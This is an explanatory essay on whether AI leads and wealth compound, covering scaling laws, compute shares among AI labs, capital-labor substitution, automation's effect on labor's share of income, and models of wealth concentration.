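The four views differ first on how much more a party can do with AI when it has more money. If ten times the money buys ten times the capability, a rich party keeps its relative lead as everyone grows. But if it buys only slightly more capability, followers can get close even while the leader outspends them.

Compute becomes cognitive labor in two ways. A company can use it to train a better model. It can also use it to run more copies of a model or to let each copy work longer on a problem.

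### The scaling law for training

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute C rises:

L(C) = L₀ + A × C⁻ᵅ

L₀ is the lowest possible loss, and it is above zero because nobody can perfectly predict what a person will write next. The rest of the loss is reducible. Researchers estimate the constants A and α from data.

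Suppose the exponent α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then removes about 11 percent of the reducible loss. The next tenfold increase removes 11 percent of what remains, and halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute. Published exponents differ a lot. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) cites an early estimate of 0.057 and uses a later one of 0.155. At 0.155, ten times the compute removes 30 percent of the reducible loss.

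Suppose that α is 0.05 and a rival always has a hundredth of the leader's compute. The rival's reducible loss is then 1.26 times the leader's. If the leader's is 1.00, the gap is 0.26. After both increase their compute a millionfold, their reducible losses are 0.50 and 0.63, and the gap has halved to 0.13. The gap shrinks because both are approaching the same floor, but the ratio is still 1.26.

### When small budgets catch up

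Gundlach and colleagues, who work at MIT, apply this law to a leader whose spending keeps growing and a "meek" follower that spends $1,000 on every model it trains. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ calculations. They assume three yearly growth rates, based on past trends:

- Better chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4.
- Better algorithms multiply what each calculation achieves by 2.8.
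- The leader's spending grows 3.57 times.

The follower benefits from better chips and algorithms, so its effective compute grows by a factor of about 3.9 a year, compared with 14 for the leader. The table shows reducible loss calculated with the formula.

| Year | Leader's budget | Leader's loss | Follower's loss | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
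| 10 | $340 million | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.088 | 7 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 19 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and halves by about year nine. Gundlach and colleagues set year 0 at 2017, when they estimate $1,000 could still pay for a leading model, so a follower with that budget would have been furthest behind around 2020. For a follower with the budget of OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, they place the peak in the early to mid-2020s. With the older exponent of 0.057, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

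The follower never fully catches up in this model, and the ratio of the two losses keeps rising. The leader's spending can't keep growing at this rate, because by year 20 its budget would be about $114 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. A slowdown would not help the leader, and Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap changes only slightly if spending stops growing after five years.

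People who only want to run a model catch up sooner than those who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of the model a user can run on a fixed budget grows ninefold each year. Training a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times the compute, so a user with a fixed budget can soon afford to run the best model available, and the gap disappears, provided the model's owner offers it for sale.

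The evidence from real models is mixed. The best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best models overall on a widely used knowledge test. But in a comparison by model size instead of price, the gap seemed constant or growing.

Two models with a small gap in loss can also differ greatly in ability. For example, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict arithmetic text well, but so little text involves arithmetic that learning them barely lowers the model's average loss. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell, with a 5 percent chance of error, which of two models predicts it better. By their formula, the judge would need about 13 tokens at the peak of the gap and still only about 30 in year 10. A human reader would need far more, but the models would still not be close to identical in year 10.

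The result applies most clearly to models that imitate human writing, because imitation limits how much there is to learn. The researchers are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from their own attempts, as many now do through reinforcement learning.

### Gaps that close and gaps that keep widening

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a larger MIT group that includes all three of these researchers, qualifies the earlier conclusion. It shows that the gap between the same two models can close on one measure of capability and widen on another.

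They consider any measure P that rises smoothly with compute, or at least never falls. The leader's compute grows by a factor b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a, both above 1. They call the measure "meek" if the gap

P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

goes to zero as time t passes, whatever the values of a, b and the starting compute C₀. Otherwise they call it "mighty".

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because the leader and the follower approach the same limit. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also requires that growth relative to log log C eventually moves in one direction.) A measure that grew exactly as fast as log log C would leave a constant gap. Log log C grows extremely slowly, and squaring the compute from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ raises it by only 0.69.

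Slower growth in compute delays the catching up, but Fogelson and colleagues also prove that it doesn't change which measures are meek, as long as compute grows at least as fast as some power of time.

| Measure | Upper limit | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting text (loss) | Yes | Closes |
| Score on a fixed test | Yes | Closes |
| Reliability, counted in nines | No | Widens |
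| Success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Yes | Closes |
| Length of task done at a fixed success rate | No | Widens |
| Win rate against a fixed opponent | Yes | Closes |
| Playing strength in games without a ceiling | No | Widens |
| How often a model misbehaves in a test | Yes | Closes |
| Expected harm, if each failure does more harm over time | No | Can widen |
| Prize for the best model | Depends on rivals | Leader keeps winning |
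| Revenue | Unknown | Unknown |

When reliability is measured in nines, 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. Each extra nine cuts the error rate by a factor of ten. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes a test score, but it matters a great deal in work with many steps.

Suppose a task fails if any step fails, and the leader makes an error on 0.1 percent of steps and the follower on 1 percent. On a 10-step task, the leader succeeds 99 percent of the time and the follower 90 percent. On a 500-step task, those rates fall to 61 percent and less than 1 percent. The longest task each can finish half the time is about 690 steps for the leader and 69 for the follower. If both then cut their error rates to a tenth, these lengths become about 6,900 and 690. The difference has grown tenfold, but the ratio is still ten to one, so the lead has not compounded.

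The ratio rises only if the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete, based on how long a person would need. They start both parties at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and let the leader's task length double every seven months. The follower moves along the same path at 55 percent of the leader's speed. The table gives the results their constants imply.

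| Start of year | Leader's task length | Follower's task length | Leader's success on 4-hour tasks | Follower's success on 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.7 hours | 37 minutes | 42% | 17% |
| 2030 | 318 hours | 8 hours | 98% | 65% |
| 2040 | 46 million hours | 5,700 hours | Nearly 100% | 99.8% |

The example is meant as an illustration, not a forecast, and the leader has recently progressed faster than it assumes. It also shows that the gap on a fixed task can grow for years before it closes. In the example, a follower that matches the leader on 4-hour tasks by 2040 is further behind on them in 2030 than in 2026.

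### Which measure matters for power

Once a cheap model can reliably do a job such as translating a contract or helping a criminal run a phishing campaign, a better one adds little. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so owning a stronger chess computer gives nobody more power over human players. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, as long as a rival's effective compute keeps growing, export controls on chips can only delay its progress on tasks like these.

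In a contest, by contrast, the opponent improves too. In the standard model of games, player i beats player j with probability

γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

where γ is a player's strength. Suppose strength rises with the square root of compute. A leader with a hundred times its rival's compute is ten times as strong and wins 91 percent of the time. If both increase their compute a thousandfold, it still wins 91 percent of the time. The follower catches up against a fixed opponent but not against the leader. If the leader's compute also grows faster, its win rate rises toward 100 percent.

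Much of what people mean by power involves contests, such as lawsuits, elections, bids for contracts and wars. Followers can take little reassurance from the earlier MIT result in these cases. But AI is only one input, and a side with the law, the votes or the territory in its favor may win with a weaker model. Some contests also limit how much skill can help, so extra compute gives no advantage in a game that both players can play perfectly.

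Money matters most for compounding because it pays for the next round of compute. Fogelson and colleagues call how revenue rises with compute a "singularly important metric" but leave it open. A small lead in quality can bring in most of the revenue if customers always pick the best model, but even a large lead may earn little extra if last year's model is good enough for them. The gap in revenue between Z.ai and OpenAI suggests that rank strongly affects revenue, although Z.ai also gives many of its models away.

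### More copies and more time

The returns on running a model are easier to see. Each copy needs about as much hardware and electricity as the last, so ten times the compute runs roughly ten times as many copies. If the copies have enough separate work to do, the owner gets ten times the labor.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted that into human work in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. In METR's tests, however, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. On that basis, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million workers,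 with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Employers would want these AI workers because they cost less per task. An hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and the same researchers estimated that GPT-5 could do an equivalent task for $1 to $10.

The capacity to run AI agents is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the AI-chip memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open-weight models. Since agents can work around the clock, each could cover three eight-hour shifts a day.

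An agent is not yet equivalent to an employee, though. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports that it tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, and that none met its standard for an employee. The worker counts therefore measure how much AI labor is available for suitable tasks, not how many jobs AI could take over.

An owner can also spend compute on letting a model try the same problem many times. Fogelson and colleagues describe a pattern in which the success rate after k attempts follows

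ln(success rate) = m × kⁿ

with m and n both negative. If a model succeeds on 10 percent of first attempts and n is −0.3, its success rate is 32 percent after 10 attempts, 56 percent after 100 and 75 percent after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in compute eventually adds less. The method also needs a reliable way to recognize a correct answer, such as a test that a program must pass.

### Where extra copies stop helping

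Many projects include steps that must happen in order. Suppose 90 percent of a job can be split among any number of AI copies and 10 percent cannot. Ten copies finish it about 5 times as fast as one, a hundred copies finish it about 9 times as fast, and no number of copies can finish it more than 10 times as fast. A leader with a hundred times its rival's copies would therefore finish that job at most about 9 times as fast as the rival, though it could take on many more jobs at once.

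Research often has to wait for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* considers automated research on chips, robots and medicine, and concludes that the number of experiments is the most likely limit on its speed. A thousand AI biologists can suggest drugs faster than a laboratory can test them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of research and development will advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. Laboratories and factories then become the limit, and although a rich party can buy these too, it can't add them as fast as it can start new copies of an AI.

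Demand is another limit. If a company offers ten times as much legal drafting, it probably has to lower the price, so its income rises less than tenfold. Demand within AI companies has not yet run out. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month in the period before October 2026. This figure doesn't measure how much more the researchers achieve.

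A company that trains a larger model also pays more to run each copy. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule under which ten times the training compute produces a model about three times as large. If the company's budget for running the model also grows tenfold, it can therefore run only about three times as many copies, although each copy is more capable.

If each new copy of a model earns as much as the last, buying more copies gives p = 1 in the formula dA/dt = c × Aᵖ, and the ratio between two actors' A stays constant. Spreading the cost of a better model over many copies can raise p above 1, while bottlenecks and falling prices for AI work bring it below 1.

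### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. It also estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because newer chips are better suited to running agents.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the companies that use the chips for frontier AI often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, up to $15 billion a year to rent a whole data center and part of a second site.

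Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
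| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, the largest user, had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, the smallest. If both used the same fraction of it for training, OpenAI's model would have only about 15 percent less reducible loss than SpaceXAI's, according to the scaling law with an exponent of 0.155. OpenAI could still run almost three times as many copies of a similar model.

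The ranking of AI companies by compute spending can also change. Anthropic spent a little over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, Anthropic would match OpenAI's spending around 2028.

The five leading companies may still pull away as a group from everyone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used less than half the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic together using 15 to 20 percent. In its scenario, those two start with 20 percent, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five.

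Growth in frontier compute would then have to slow to the pace of chip production. Spending on AI chips and data centers was heading toward $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1 percent of world output. To keep frontier compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double that spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Compute can therefore become more concentrated for several years without lasting feedback, but the trend can't continue for long unless AI starts to pay for itself on an enormous scale.

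### Whether falling prices help the follower as much

The price of AI at a given level of performance was falling 13-fold a year by September 2026, according to Epoch AI. This doesn't change the relative gap in how many copies of an AI two buyers can run, if both can buy at that price. A leader with $100 million and a follower with $1 million can each run 13 times as many copies as a year earlier, so the leader can still run 100 times as many as the follower.

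Cheaper AI helps the follower more than the leader when each needs only a fixed amount. A small law firm that wants ten agents may soon be able to afford them, while a large competitor gains little from a thousand if it has work for only fifty. The follower gets no such advantage in a contest that rewards whoever runs more copies.

The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. When rental prices rise, a follower with a fixed budget gets less time on the chips, while a company whose revenue is tripling can outbid it.

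Better algorithms may not reach everyone equally either. Fogelson and colleagues note that many improvements help most at large scale, and that companies can keep their own discoveries secret. In the *Meek Models* model, if the $1,000 follower got better chips but none of the better algorithms, its gap in loss would peak at 0.55 instead of 0.20 and take about 22 years instead of nine to fall to half its peak.

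## Whether capital will still need human labor

Trammell and Patel's forecast that owners will receive nearly all income depends on how easily capital can replace labor, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

### How the elasticity sets the capital share

Call the elasticity s. When wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of using capital, firms raise capital per worker by s percent. The relationship also runs in reverse. If capital per worker rises tenfold, wages must rise relative to the return on capital by a factor of 10 to the power 1/s before firms will use all of it. The split of income then follows

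capital income / labor income = B × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

where K/L is capital per worker and B depends on technology.

Suppose capital owners start with 30 percent of income and capital per worker rises tenfold. If s is 0.5, wages rise a hundredfold relative to the return on capital. The tenfold increase in capital only partly offsets this, so the capital share falls to about 4 percent. If s is 2, relative wages rise only about 3.2 times, and the capital share rises to more than half.

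| Elasticity s | Capital share after a tenfold rise in capital per worker |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% |
| 0.7 | 13.8% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 1.25 | 40.4% |
| 2 | 57.5% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 81.1% |

The table holds technology fixed. An invention that lets machines take over a job changes B and can raise the capital share even when s is below one.

### What the estimates measure

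Most estimates put s below one. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. The 3,186 estimates collected in *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2019) averaged 0.9. Correcting for publication bias and differences in method lowered that average to 0.3.

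The estimates vary so much partly because economists can't measure the elasticity from historical data alone. Wages, capital and technology all change together, so an economist who sees the capital share rise can't tell whether firms responded to prices or to a new invention. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, avoided this problem by comparing American factories in places with different wages. They used wage differences with causes outside the factories, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers.

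Oberfield and Raval found an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.3 to 0.5 within a single plant. When wages rise, plants that rely more on machines also take business from plants that rely more on workers, which raises the elasticity for manufacturing as a whole to between 0.5 and 0.7. They also list a few higher estimates, including Piketty's range of 1.3 to 1.6.

Piketty's argument also requires a higher elasticity than it first appears to. Owners can spend only what is left after they replace worn-out capital, so Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, argues that the relevant elasticity is net of depreciation, which is always lower than the gross elasticity. Suppose owners receive 40 of every 100 units of gross output and use 15 to replace worn-out capital. Their net share is 25 out of 85, or 29 percent. The elasticity shrinks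 in the same proportion as the share, so a gross elasticity of 1.25 becomes a net elasticity of about 0.92.

Rognlie also found that accumulation poorly explains the past rise in the capital share. In the G7 countries between 1948 and 2010, the long-run increase came entirely from housing, which rose from about 3 percent of net income to 9 percent. In the rest of the private sector, capital's share fell from 23 percent to 20 percent. Rognlie attributes much of the housing increase to expensive construction and scarce land.

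This is good evidence that saving more would not, by itself, have made owners' share keep rising in the twentieth century. But a low s protects workers much less against new technology. Labor's share of income in American manufacturing fell by more than 15 percentage points over several decades, even though s was well below one. Oberfield and Raval calculate that technical change alone lowered the share by 20 points between 1970 and 2010, and that changes in the relative cost of labor and capital offset only part of the loss. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recalls that David Ricardo concluded in 1821 that machinery could hurt workers, and adds that such change can lower wages while output grows.

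The estimates also cannot show what happens when machines do every task, because they come from factories that needed people to run, repair and supervise the equipment. A machine that needs no people and can do everything a worker does is a perfect substitute for the worker, whatever the elasticity of substitution was before.

### Tasks that hold up everything else

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a long list of tasks. A firm does each task with either a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. More of one task can't easily make up for too little of another, so a carmaker with unlimited windshields still needs engines. Jones and Tonetti call the scarcest tasks "weak links" and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

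In Jones and Tonetti's model, better machines lower capital's share of income, because the work that machines already do becomes plentiful and cheap. Automating more tasks raises that share. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept multiplying. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the overall capital share would have dropped to almost zero by 2023. It was 42 percent, because firms kept automating tasks.

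The size of this effect is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they describe as "heroic". Based on those judgments, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

The same reasoning suggests that AI's products could become so cheap that customers spend little on them. Suppose AI supplied unlimited amounts of all the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of output. Total output would rise by less than 20 percent in Jones and Tonetti's model, because the other two-thirds would still limit production. In a competitive market, the price of the cognitive work would fall so far that its sellers earned almost nothing. A monopolist could avoid this by restricting supply.

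The capital share in the long run depends on the last few tasks:

- If 3 percent of tasks always need people, the capital share eventually falls to zero, because workers on those tasks hold up all further growth and collect nearly all the income.
- If people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the capital share stays at about 36 percent.
- If machines take over every task, it rises to 100 percent.

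When Jones and Tonetti base the model on the whole private economy, growth looks the same in all three cases for 75 years. When they assume that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth in the three cases diverges well before 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

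The pace of automation matters too. Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, study an economy that gets ever closer to automating everything. The capital share approaches 100 percent only if

θ > (1 − s) × (A − δ − ρ)

θ is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A is the output of a unit of capital under full automation, δ is depreciation, and ρ is the return owners require for waiting. If automation is slower than this threshold, capital accumulates faster than new tasks open up to it, so labor stays scarce and wages grow as fast as the economy.

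If s is 0.5, Bond and Kremens's figures imply that θ would have to be at least 2.4 percent a year. Bond and Kremens estimate that θ was about 0.9 percent between 1970 and 2019. Jones and Tonetti put it at 4 percent in the computer sector, so AI that automated the whole economy at that pace might cross the threshold. The comparison is rough, because 2.4 percent is a minimum and the two models treat improvements in machines differently.

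### Paying for a person

Even if machines could do every task, customers might still want a human to do some of them. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects people to move into a "relational sector", where the human is part of what the customer pays for. He compares this shift to the one that moved 40 percent of American workers off farms.

In a conversation with Patel and Trammell, Imas said that performers are a misleading example of this sector. A doctor's practice could automate its insurance forms and calls to drug companies and still employ a doctor to deliver the diagnosis, if patients would pay more for that. He also described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued a human-made print far more than an AI-made one. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, but the AI-made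 print's price didn't change. Imas thinks buyers wanted a connection with the artist. If so, the premium could shrink when one person serves many customers.

Trammell takes the argument seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He describes someone who gets satisfaction

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human service. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. Yet if L stays at 1 while K grows from 1 to 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human service rises from 9 percent to 52 percent and then 99 percent. The buyer has so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing.

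He nevertheless expects labor's share to fall, for several reasons. Other things besides human service will stay scarce, such as mined resources. In the United States, mining makes up 1.2 percent of output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent. Spending on lawsuits, marketing and weapons can also keep growing, because each side wants more than its rival has. And some people, such as philanthropists or anyone who wants to live longer, never run out of uses for capital.

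Consumers' limited time also limits demand for human labor. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not take one with a human driver even if it were free, because the ride takes time they could use for something better. Human entertainment could lose its audience in the same way if machines offered something much more absorbing.

Trammell's main argument is that new products keep drawing spending away from existing goods and services. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, because other companies kept inventing alternatives. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unable to foresee cars and smartphones, might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Trammell expects AI to keep inventing things that people want more than human company, so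 demand for human service would slow the fall in labor's share of income but not reverse it.

The Mongolian example supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that new goods can keep singers' share of spending small, but people also built the cars and smartphones, so labor as a whole lost little. The soda example is also weak, because few people care who provides their soda, while many care who their therapist is. Trammell grants that people watch human chess players more than machines that play better. Imas argues that nobody can settle the question yet, because economists have hardly measured how much extra customers would pay to keep a person involved.

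### Wages after full automation

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which enough compute can do any job. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

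Wages do not fall to zero, because compute is scarce and a worker saves some of it. But nobody will pay a worker more than the compute that could replace her costs, even for a job that machines never actually take. Labor's share of income therefore can't exceed

H / (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's total compute and H is the amount needed to replace everyone's work. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second for a human brain. Taking the lower figure, 8 billion people amount to 8 × 10²⁵. Once the world had that much compute, labor's share could be at most 50 percent, and with a hundred times as much it could be at most 1 percent. Restrepo puts today's total at about 10²¹, so the limit would mean little for now even if AI could already do every job.

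Workers as a group would still earn more than before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a separate economy without AI and earn their old wages there. This argument can fail if the rest of the economy outbids them for land or energy. Even if it holds, some workers could still earn less than before.

Restrepo disagrees with Imas about whether anything can replace a human presence. He assumes that enough compute can always make up for its absence, and asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist when a superhuman AI team was available at any hour. If some patients would insist at any price, the cost of compute would no longer limit what a therapist could earn. Even then, labor's share of income would stay high only if people spent a steady part of their growing income on such services.

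### The labor share so far

In Jones and Tonetti's data, workers' share of income in American private business fell from 67 percent in 2000 to 58 percent in 2023. Economists dispute how much of this decline is real. Imas points to research that finds no long-run fall when the accounting rules stay the same. Rognlie notes that the official American measure probably exaggerates the decline because it assumes the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees.

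These figures end before AI agents came into wide use, so they can't show what agents are doing to the labor share. According to Imas, the employment rate for Americans of prime working age was higher in 2026 than at any time except around 2000. But employment can stay high while pay falls. When American phone companies replaced their operators with machines between 1920 and 1940, many operators found other work at lower wages.

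The price of compute is a clue to owners' income. For decades, computing power became cheaper so quickly that its share of income fell even as its use grew rapidly. Yet Patel points out that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. If demand keeps growing this fast, compute's share of income could rise rather than shrink as it did after 2000. But a few years of high prices could also mean that chipmakers have not yet caught up with demand.

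### What each answer means for the gap

Suppose a tenth of the population owns all the capital and the other nine-tenths do all the work. The table shows how much an average owner would earn compared with an average worker.

| What happens to human work | Capital share | Owner's income relative to a worker's |
|---|---|---|
| A few essential tasks always need people | Falls toward 0% | Falls toward zero |
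| People's tasks dwindle but never run out | Settles near 36% | About 5 times |
| Accumulation stops early, as in Albrecht's example | Settles at 80% | 36 times |
| Machines can do all essential work | Rises toward 100% | 891 times at a 99% share, and still rising |

If Trammell is right, demand for human service would only delay the last outcome. If labor's share starts at 64 percent and halves every decade, the ratio reaches 891 after 60 years, or after 120 years if the share halves every two decades. If Imas is right that people will keep paying for human service, the gap could level off instead, even if machines can do everything.

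Trammell warns that a few star performers could earn most of what remains of labor income. The labor share would then look healthy while ordinary workers fell as far behind as they would under full automation.

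## Whether wealth concentration reaches a steady state

Comparing an average owner with an average worker leaves out the gaps among owners. Luck alone can make some owners richer than others, even if they all have equal skill and save the same share of their returns. How wide these gaps grow depends on what pulls fortunes back toward the average. If the pull is strong enough, the distribution of wealth reaches a steady state, keeping its shape while individuals move up and down within it.

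### How luck separates identical investors

Suppose four people have $100 each, and every year a separate coin toss for each person raises or lowers their wealth by 20 percent. If two people win in the first year, and one of those winners and one of the losers win in the second, one person ends up with $144, two have $96 and one has $64. The average is still $100, but the richest person now holds 36 percent of the wealth, up from 25 percent.

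A gain and a loss of the same percentage leave an investor with less than they started with, because each multiplies their current wealth. A few lucky investors pull up the average, so the typical investor falls behind it. The median fortune grows more slowly than the average one by about v²/2 a year, where v is the volatility (standard deviation) of yearly returns. If v is 0.2, the difference is about 2 percentage points a year.

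The table shows what happens to wealth in a large population when everyone starts with the same amount, volatility is 0.2, and nothing narrows the gaps between fortunes.

| Years | Share of wealth held by the richest 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 9% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 69% |
| 400 | 95% |

*A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration* (2022) points out that in many economic models, random differences in returns are enough on their own to push wealth concentration arbitrarily high. In the long run, the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent, or by any smaller top fraction, approaches 100 percent in these models.

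In this example, nobody's lead compounds in the strict sense, because a large fortune has the same chance of growing by a given percentage as a small one. This is the p = 1 case of dA/dt = c × Aᵖ with luck added. The top share still rises because the people at the top in any year are those who have been luckiest so far.

### A pull toward the average

In real economies, taxes pay for benefits, heirs divide estates, rich people spend their money and newcomers build fortunes of their own. Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, combine all these forces into a single reallocation rate, t. Everyone pays a fraction t of their wealth into a common pool each year, and the pool pays everyone the same amount. Over a short period such as a year, a person's wealth x changes by roughly

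x × (m + v × ε) − t × (x − average x)

where m is the average growth rate and ε is a random number, drawn separately for each person, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

When t is 0.02, someone with ten times the average wealth loses a net 1.8 percent of her wealth to the pool each year, while someone with a tenth of the average gains a net 18 percent.

A steady state exists whenever t is above zero. Bouchaud and Mézard, in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, had already worked out its shape for an equivalent equation. Among the rich, the number of people with more than a given amount of wealth falls as a power of that amount, a pattern known as a Pareto tail. The tail exponent is

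1 + 2t/v²

and a lower exponent means more concentration. With an exponent of 2, fortunes above $1 billion are a hundredth as common as fortunes above $100 million. With an exponent of 1.1, they are about a thirteenth as common.

The table uses a volatility of 0.2, so v² is 0.04. The third column treats the whole distribution as Pareto, a common shortcut, and the fourth uses the exact steady state that Bouchaud and Mézard derived. The last column gives their measure of how long a person's present wealth predicts her future wealth.

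| Reallocation rate t | Tail exponent | Top 1% share, Pareto shortcut | Top 1% share, exact | Time for positions to reshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 10% | 14% | 50 years |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 22% | 27% | 89 years |
| 0.002 | 1.1 | 66% | 69% | 165 years |
| 0 or less | None | Rises toward 100% | Rises toward 100% | Never |

So we can infer little about inequality from the existence of a steady state. At a reallocation rate of 0.2 percent a year, the distribution settles with 1 percent of people holding two-thirds of all wealth. It also settles so slowly that tax law, technology and the population would all change first.

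### Negative reallocation in the United States

Many economists assume that the distribution they observe is already in a steady state, then work out which forces would produce it. Berman and colleagues wanted to avoid that assumption because it rules out a negative t before anyone looks at the data.

They used estimates of American wealth shares from 1917 to 2012 that the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman had derived from income tax records. Average wealth per person grew about 2.1 percent a year over that period. They estimated volatility from the daily movements of the Dow Jones stock index, which gave an average of 0.16. They then simulated a million people, starting from the 1917 wealth distribution. For each year, they looked for the value of t that would make the simulated top share match the recorded share the next year, and they smoothed the results over ten years.

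The reallocation rate was negative during the stock market boom of the 1920s and positive during the New Deal. It never rose above about 0.02, and it has been negative since the mid-1980s. Other measures of inequality, including the Gini coefficient, showed the same pattern. Berman and colleagues write that the negative rates "came as a shock", because they had expected taxes and welfare spending to keep the rate above zero.

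When t is negative, the model has no steady state. Everyone pays the same amount, and the proceeds go to people in proportion to their wealth, much as rents go to landlords. People below the average eventually fall into debt, and the debts and the fortunes both grow exponentially.

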